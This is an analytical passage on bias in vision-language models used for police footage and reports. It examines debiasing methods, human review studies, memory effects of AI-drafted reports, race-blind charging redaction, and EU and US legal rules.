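Xiang and colleagues also replaced the photographs in the examples with generated pictures and kept the captions. Most models then mentioned gender less often. This could lower the error rate simply because a caption that doesn't mention gender can't get it wrong. Blind users might also lose information they wanted.

To address this objection, the researchers recalculated the bias using only captions that mentioned gender. The gap still shrank in most comparisons, although usually by less than half a percentage point, and it grew in a few. But a model that mentions gender less often may do so only for the easiest pictures, and so make fewer mistakes without being less biased. A fairer test would compare captions only for pictures where the model mentions gender under both conditions.

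Refusals can go unnoticed in a similar way. In their multiple-choice tests, Xiao and colleagues used the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model would have declined in normal use. This gives an answer to compare for every picture, but it can't show whether a fix makes refusals more common. The limitation may matter less for the open models, which usually gave a definite answer. In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases*, the typical share of "unsure" answers ranged from 9% to 31% across model families, even though a photograph couldn't settle any of the questions. The limitation matters more for models such as GPT-5, which refuse far more often.

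### Does a fix work on the next task?

A method's results in one test format don't reliably predict its results in another. Self-Debias, a rival method that Xiao and colleagues tested, compares a model's normal answer with a deliberately biased one. It barely changed LLaVA-1.5's gender bias in multiple-choice questions (23.2 before and 23.3 after), but it reduced stereotyped words in the model's image captions by 17%.

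The size of the original bias also varies between tasks. Xiang and colleagues found almost no gender gap in Phi-3.5-vision's captions when the model was given no examples. But when it had to choose pronouns, its error rate was 13 points higher for men than for women in one test and 36 points higher in another. A correction strong enough for the pronoun task could easily create a new bias in the captions.

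CED has the best evidence of working across tasks, since it reduced bias in occupation choices, racial associations and free descriptions. But the researchers adjusted its strength for each test and used only still images. For video, a developer would also need to check that the shifted vectors stay consistent from frame to frame and don't change who appears to attack whom. Combining CED with role-graph instructions would require a new audit of both, because a fix for stereotyped wording could still introduce errors about the event.

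## Can human review and legal rules stop a distorted account from doing harm?

Technical fixes leave some errors in place, so most plans for using VLMs in sensitive settings have a person check the output before anyone acts on it. A reviewer who has the recording can catch an invented detail, such as a crowbar that isn't in the footage. Differences in how the model describes different groups are much harder to catch, because they appear only across many accounts and a reviewer reads them one at a time.

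Suppose a model falsely accuses 100 of 1,000 people in group A and 50 of 1,000 in group B, and reviewers catch 60% of the false accusations in each group. They prevent 90 false accusations, but 40 people in group A and 20 in group B still face one, so the risk is still twice as high in group A. To make the risk equal, reviewers would have to catch a larger share of the errors about group A, and most would need to know that the model is biased against that group.

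### Following a biased recommendation

Experiments on hiring suggest that reviewers often catch much less than 60%. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations and choose three of five candidates to interview for each job. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and one was an unqualified candidate included to disguise the test's purpose. The researchers had checked that the other four were about equally qualified.

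The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, which let them set the bias exactly. In the "moderate" condition, they copied the bias they had measured in real language models. For high-status jobs, for instance, 83.5% of the recommendations favoured white candidates over Black ones. In the "severe" condition, every recommendation favoured the same group.

People chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. With biased AI, they chose the group it favoured up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the bias matched common stereotypes or contradicted them, so people were mostly following the AI rather than their own prejudices. The recommendations influenced even some participants who considered them poor or unimportant.

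Because the candidates were equally qualified, the AI's preference was a convenient tie-breaker, and nobody could call any single choice wrong. People might resist the AI more when the evidence clearly contradicts it, but a reviewer watching ambiguous footage is in much the same position as these participants. If a clip doesn't show whether the person at the window lives there, nothing in it contradicts a model's description of that person as a "burglar".

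Professionals did no better in an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission, asked 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some participants had no AI, while others had either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. Participants were equally likely to follow either model, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

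Money may partly explain this. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and the generic hiring model was more accurate than the fair one (91% compared with 85%, though the researchers didn't check this on separate data). Following the generic model could therefore seem more profitable. Employees face similar pressure. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. People also overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

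Some evidence favours human judgement. Kaya (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation led to fairer results. These recruiters formed their own view of the candidates, whereas participants in the other two experiments started with a recommendation. The comparison wasn't a randomised experiment, so differences between the jobs could also have contributed. The finding is still a reason to have reviewers watch a clip and note what happened before they read the model's account.

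### Does a warning help?

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a more detailed warning. They asked 48 people to grant or deny parole based on short profiles with photographs. Participants decided alone, with AI recommendations, or with recommendations and a chart showing how biased the AI was. The researchers measured bias as the gap between a participant's denial rates for two groups, regardless of which group was denied more often. The average gap was smallest with the chart, and the researchers concluded that such explanations reduce bias.

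But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. If someone tosses a coin for each of *m* people in each of two groups, the average gap is

(number of ways to choose *m* items from 2*m*) ÷ 2²ᵐ

With four people in each group, this is 70 ÷ 256, or 27.3%. The table compares the reported gaps with those from coin tosses, in percentage points.

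| Condition | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Average gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, 8 decisions | 27.1 | 22.9 | 27.3 |
| Recommendations, 16 decisions | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| Recommendations and chart, 32 decisions | 14.4 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

Chance could account for nearly all of the improvement. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the experiment found no significant effect from the number of decisions, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures. The experiment was also designed to balance recommendations between groups, so it couldn't test whether people correct a biased model.

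Simple labels have also worked poorly. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 people in which a misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Warning them in advance lowered their general trust in AI but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence, and a disclaimer had no effect either. Labels such as "AI-generated" encourage caution but don't show readers which sentence is wrong.

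### When a report changes a memory

A reviewer who witnessed the event may fail to correct a distorted account, because reading it can alter what they remember. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they perceived it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

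Actively looking for errors and watching body-worn video both reduced these effects. The paper's abstract calls the safeguards "largely effective", while the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), calls the protection partial. The participants had only read about the incident, so the effect could be larger or smaller for an officer who was there.

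Faulty reports written by people can also mislead reviewers. CREST's *In the misinformation age, remember that your memories might be fake news* describes a study in which participants watched body-worn video of an officer hitting an unarmed civilian with a baton, then read the officer's inaccurate report. Their answers about the incident often matched the report. Watching the footage first therefore doesn't reliably protect reviewers from being misled by a report they read afterwards.

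Altered pictures carry a similar risk. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) concerns false memories from AI-edited images and videos. In one hypothetical example, a photo app automatically removes bystanders from a picture that later becomes relevant to a crime, and the owner gives false testimony that matches the edited version. Even an accurate VLM description of the edited picture would leave out the bystanders.

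### Ninety-two supervisors and eighty reports

Many US police officers have a supervisor who must approve their reports. The criminologist Ian Adams and his colleagues tested whether this catches problems in AI-drafted reports. Their 92 reviewers, all ranked sergeant or above, had an average of nearly 22 years' experience approving reports. They made 354 evaluations of 80 reports from a randomised trial. Officers had written 20 of these reports with Draft One, a tool made by Axon, according to the ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation.

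The reviewers did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted reports. They found no overall difference in quality, but rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy (p = 0.038). Adams estimates the effect as a drop from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Yet the reviewers approved about 22% of each kind of report, so they were no stricter with the kind they considered less accurate.

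The accuracy result is weaker than it may seem, because accuracy was one of several qualities the reviewers rated, and a p-value of 0.038 would not be significant after a standard correction for six tests. The ratings also measure perceived accuracy, not the number of errors found by checking reports against the recordings. The identical approval rates are a better reason for concern, because approval allows a report to enter the case file.

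Draft One, which isn't a VLM, works from a transcript of the body camera's audio. It can't misread a face or mistake a hand for a gun, but it also leaves out anything that nobody mentioned. A deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, quoted by the digital rights organisation EFF, made the same point about things an officer sees but doesn't say. The reviewers in Adams's study rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete in this respect.

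A draft report can mark missing details for the officer to fill in. The example in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* contains bracketed instructions to insert details such as the reason for giving a driver a warning instead of a citation. The officer has to notice and fill in each gap. If a VLM stated the missing detail as fact, no bracket would prompt the officer to think about it.

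### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Human review can also find an error without stopping the harm. On 20 October 2025, 17-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside his high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, when a camera system mistook a crisp packet for a gun. Police officers arrived with their weapons drawn, forced him to his knees, handcuffed him and searched him, according to Lungu and Johnson in *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*.

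According to BBC News, human reviewers had checked the alert and correctly found that the crisp packet was no threat. The school's principal missed their finding and contacted the school's safety team, which called the police, so the people who responded acted on the original alert.

The system was a weapon detector, which doesn't write descriptions, so the case isn't evidence of how often VLMs make such mistakes. It does show how a warning can lose its uncertainty as it passes between people. Lungu and Johnson explain that these systems produce probabilities and send an alert when the probability reaches a threshold set by a vendor or agency. The person who receives the alert may learn only that there is a possible gun. A VLM's sentence can lose its uncertainty in the same way if a dispatcher shortens "a person holding what may be a gun" to "a person with a gun".

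If a warning can bring armed police, any cancellation needs to reach everyone who received the warning. The responding officers should also be able to see the original image, so they don't have to rely on someone else's summary.

### Links from each claim to the recording

An evidence anchor is a time interval attached to a claim so that a reviewer can check it against the recording. If a report says that an officer used a Taser between 02:14 and 02:19, a defence lawyer can go straight to those five seconds. Mustafa and Husain attach an anchor to every event and line of speech in their tests. They argue that people also need to know which model produced a claim and how often that model makes errors in similar conditions.

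Anchors help reviewers catch invented events and reversed roles, but they don't reveal omissions, because an event missing from the account has no anchor. In the window clip, a reviewer who checked every anchored statement could confirm that the person climbed in and never learn about the key. To find omissions, reviewers have to watch some of the footage that the account doesn't mention.

The interval may also be imprecise. In Mustafa and Husain's test, even when the best system reported an event correctly, its interval had an average overlap of only 0.44 with the reference interval. If both intervals last ten seconds, an overlap of 0.44 means they share about six seconds. The missing four seconds could show who pushed first. A viewing tool should therefore start playback well before the anchor.

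Mustafa and Husain didn't test whether anchors make people more careful. They warn that a link to the footage can make a wrong statement look as though someone has checked it. A rushed reviewer may trust the link without opening it.

The researchers also propose two readiness levels for police AI. For "assistive" tasks, a person must check the output before relying on it. Knife matching is at this level because an analyst can compare the suggested product with the actual knife. For "verify" tasks, someone must check every output used against its source. These tasks include describing and transcribing body-worn video, since about one in seven events reported by even the best system was unsupported.

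The levels usefully connect the amount of checking to the type of task, but nobody has tested them in practice. Full verification could also take up much of the time the model saves, which Mustafa and Husain didn't measure. Both levels apply only to outputs that someone uses, so neither would catch misconduct in a recording that a model ranked as uninteresting. A department would need to review a random sample of low-ranked footage to look for such cases.

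### Keeping the recording and the first draft

Reviewers need the original recording for every other check, because they can't tell from a summary alone whether it is accurate. Keeping the first AI draft lets them compare it with the signed report to see which statements came from the model and what the officer changed. If the draft mentions a crowbar that isn't in the recording and the signed report leaves it out, the officer probably noticed the error. If the signed report also mentions the crowbar, the officer adopted the error.

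The comparison can't show what the officer would have remembered without reading the draft, unless the officer writes or dictates a short account first. That account would preserve a version that the model hadn't influenced, though it wouldn't make the officer's memory accurate or remove the officer's bias. Auditors could also use a collection of first drafts to look for differences between groups, which no single case can reveal.

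### Hiding race from prosecutors

Since 2025, California has required prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a report that omits names, mentions of race or ethnicity, and descriptions of skin colour. The state passed this "race-blind charging" law in 2022. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, their program, which uses language models to remove this information. Prosecutors used bc2 in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

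The program removed most of the details the law covers. In a test on 1,067 US police reports, 98.2% of the narratives contained at least one such detail before redaction, compared with 3.3% afterwards. But other details can still suggest a person's race. In 1,445 reports, the researchers had an AI model rate clues such as clothing, neighbourhood and way of speaking, then used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was non-white. The table gives the AUC of these predictions (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) for comparisons within the same county. These figures assume that each redaction was complete.

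| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 |
| After the removals that California requires | 0.702 |
| After bc2's further removals, such as locations and hairstyles | 0.627 |
| Basic facts only, such as the alleged offence | 0.529 |

The basic facts are unavoidable, so the avoidable signal left by the legal minimum is 0.702 − 0.529 = 0.173. The extra removals eliminate about 43% of it. Experienced prosecutors might be better or worse at guessing than this statistical model.

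It is still unclear whether race-blind review makes charging fairer. Walia and colleagues describe earlier evidence of racial bias in charging decisions as mixed. They have finished a randomised trial but don't report its results in their paper. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2024) describes the plan for the trial, which was to cover about 49,000 cases. Prosecutors in the race-blind group first record a decision based on the redacted report. They then see all the evidence, including photographs and video, and must explain any change to their decision.

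The two stages are necessary because video is hard to redact. They also record whether decisions tend to become harsher for one group once prosecutors see the images. But an earlier experiment suggests that seeing race does not always increase harshness. Mallari, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, asked 1,600 online workers to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The workers predicted reoffending for 54.7% of defendants when given no information about race and 53.1% when given a photograph and a racial label.

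Redaction would do little about a biased VLM description. If the model writes "creeps" for a Black man and "walks" for a white man, a redaction program removes "Black" and "white" but leaves the verbs. It also leaves errors such as a reversed role or an invented weapon, while removing information that might have led the prosecutor to suspect bias. Lu and Mungan (2026) make a related argument in *Contagious Discrimination*, that biased policing or charging can affect a case even when the court's rules are race-blind.

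### European law

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5 prohibits using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. This ban would cover a system that judged from a portrait whether someone was likely to become a murderer, if police used it to assess that person's risk of offending.

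Article 5 also prohibits systems that categorise individuals from biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover gender, age or disability, and it exempts labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets and categorising biometric data in law enforcement. A system designed to sort shoppers by race from their faces would fairly clearly violate the ban. A general-purpose VLM that writes "an Asian woman" in a caption is a much harder case, because the Act's definition of biometric categorisation depends on the system's purpose and on technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics.

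The high-risk list in Annex III of the EU AI Act includes systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence or to profile people during an investigation, and systems that help judges research and interpret facts. It also covers biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected traits where the Act doesn't ban it. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Systems used for some narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, unless they profile people.

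Under the Act's original timetable, these high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses above. Anyone relying on the duties will need to check the start date in the amended text.

Human oversight is one of the main duties, and Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard its output. Gaudeul and colleagues' results suggest that awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since professionals followed a model they knew could discriminate. An organisation with a qualified reviewer and full documentation could still approve biased accounts. A better test of oversight would be to insert known errors and measure how many of them reviewers catch for each group.

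EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. An employer can't necessarily avoid this rule by adding a person who routinely accepts the model's answer. The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 *Schufa* judgment that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Separate rules apply when police process data to investigate crimes.

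### Police reports and evidence in the United States

California's Senate Bill 524 has governed AI-written police reports since 1 January 2026. If an officer uses AI for any part of an official report, the report must disclose this and identify the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any video or audio it drew on.

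The law covers a VLM's description of body-worn video if the description becomes part of an official report. A defence lawyer can learn from the disclosure that a draft exists and ask for it, which is probably more useful than the disclosure's effect on a reader's trust. But the law doesn't set a maximum error rate or require the agency to compare errors between groups. It also doesn't cover a model that only selects which footage a supervisor watches.

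The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply in court when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The judge could admit the evidence only if it met the existing standards for experts, which require sufficient data and reliable methods applied reliably. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025. Under the normal procedure, the rule couldn't take effect before 1 December 2027, so it isn't binding law in December 2026.

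Even if the rule is adopted, it might not apply to a plain account of a scene, because a witness doesn't have to be an expert to testify that one man pushed another. It would more clearly apply to an analysis that estimated the speed of the push from the pixels. If an officer adopts an AI draft and then testifies in person, the evidence is the officer's testimony, and the rule wouldn't directly address the draft's influence on the officer's memory.

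The rule would also come too late for many defendants. Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that police reports affect whether there are grounds for an arrest, whether someone stays in jail before trial, and what plea bargain they accept. Most of the federal rules of evidence don't apply to bail hearings or warrant applications, and a defendant who pleads guilty has no trial.

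The table shows how the three sets of rules would treat different uses, assuming that each use took place where the rules apply.

| Use of a VLM | EU AI Act | California's report law | Proposed Rule 707 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting part of an officer's report | High-risk if it evaluates evidence or profiles people | Covered | Usually not, if the officer testifies |
| Choosing which footage a supervisor watches | May be outside the high-risk list | Not covered | Not covered |
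| Advising a household to call the police | Not on the high-risk list | Not covered | Not covered |
| Helping a judge interpret a recording | High-risk | Not covered | Only if a party offers the output as evidence |

These rules mostly cover what police and courts do with AI, which leaves a gap for the doorbell camera. It can send police to a stranger's location based on a description that nobody has reviewed. Anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws may still apply to the company that sells the camera.

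### Assistance or prohibition

Supporters of assistive use point out that much footage goes unwatched. In a year-long trial in London, cited by Mustafa and Husain, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of video, and prosecutors and investigators often couldn't view it. A model that finds a use of force in an unwatched recording could expose misconduct. Officers' reports also contain errors and prejudice, so it is fair to compare a checked AI account with the report an officer would have written.

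The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* treats the savings and reliability of AI report drafting as things departments need to establish. Many would struggle to do this alone, because about three quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers and very few have AI experts. State or national bodies would probably have to run the tests and publish the results. The evidence of savings is also poor so far. The ACLU quotes Adams's summary of independent research, which includes a study in which another AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

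The ACLU (2024) argues that police shouldn't use AI to draft reports at all. Its strongest reason is that reading a draft can alter the officer's memory, and nobody can later separate the original memory from the suggestion. More accurate drafts would make this less frequent, but courts would still have no way to detect the remaining cases. A ban also doesn't depend on reviewers noticing subtle errors, which Adams's study gives little reason to expect. But a ban on drafting can't stop an officer from privately asking a chatbot about a clip, and it doesn't reduce human bias in reports.

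The argument for prohibition is weaker when a model only helps someone find footage, because a false alarm wastes just a few minutes if the reviewer watches the clip before acting. The argument is stronger when the model writes the first account that a witness reads, and stronger still when the recording can't contain the answer. No reviewer can verify from a mugshot whether someone deserves bail, and the models that tried it gave denials that were almost worthless. Anchors and drafts can't fix that kind of task, because the recording has no moment for the reviewer to check.
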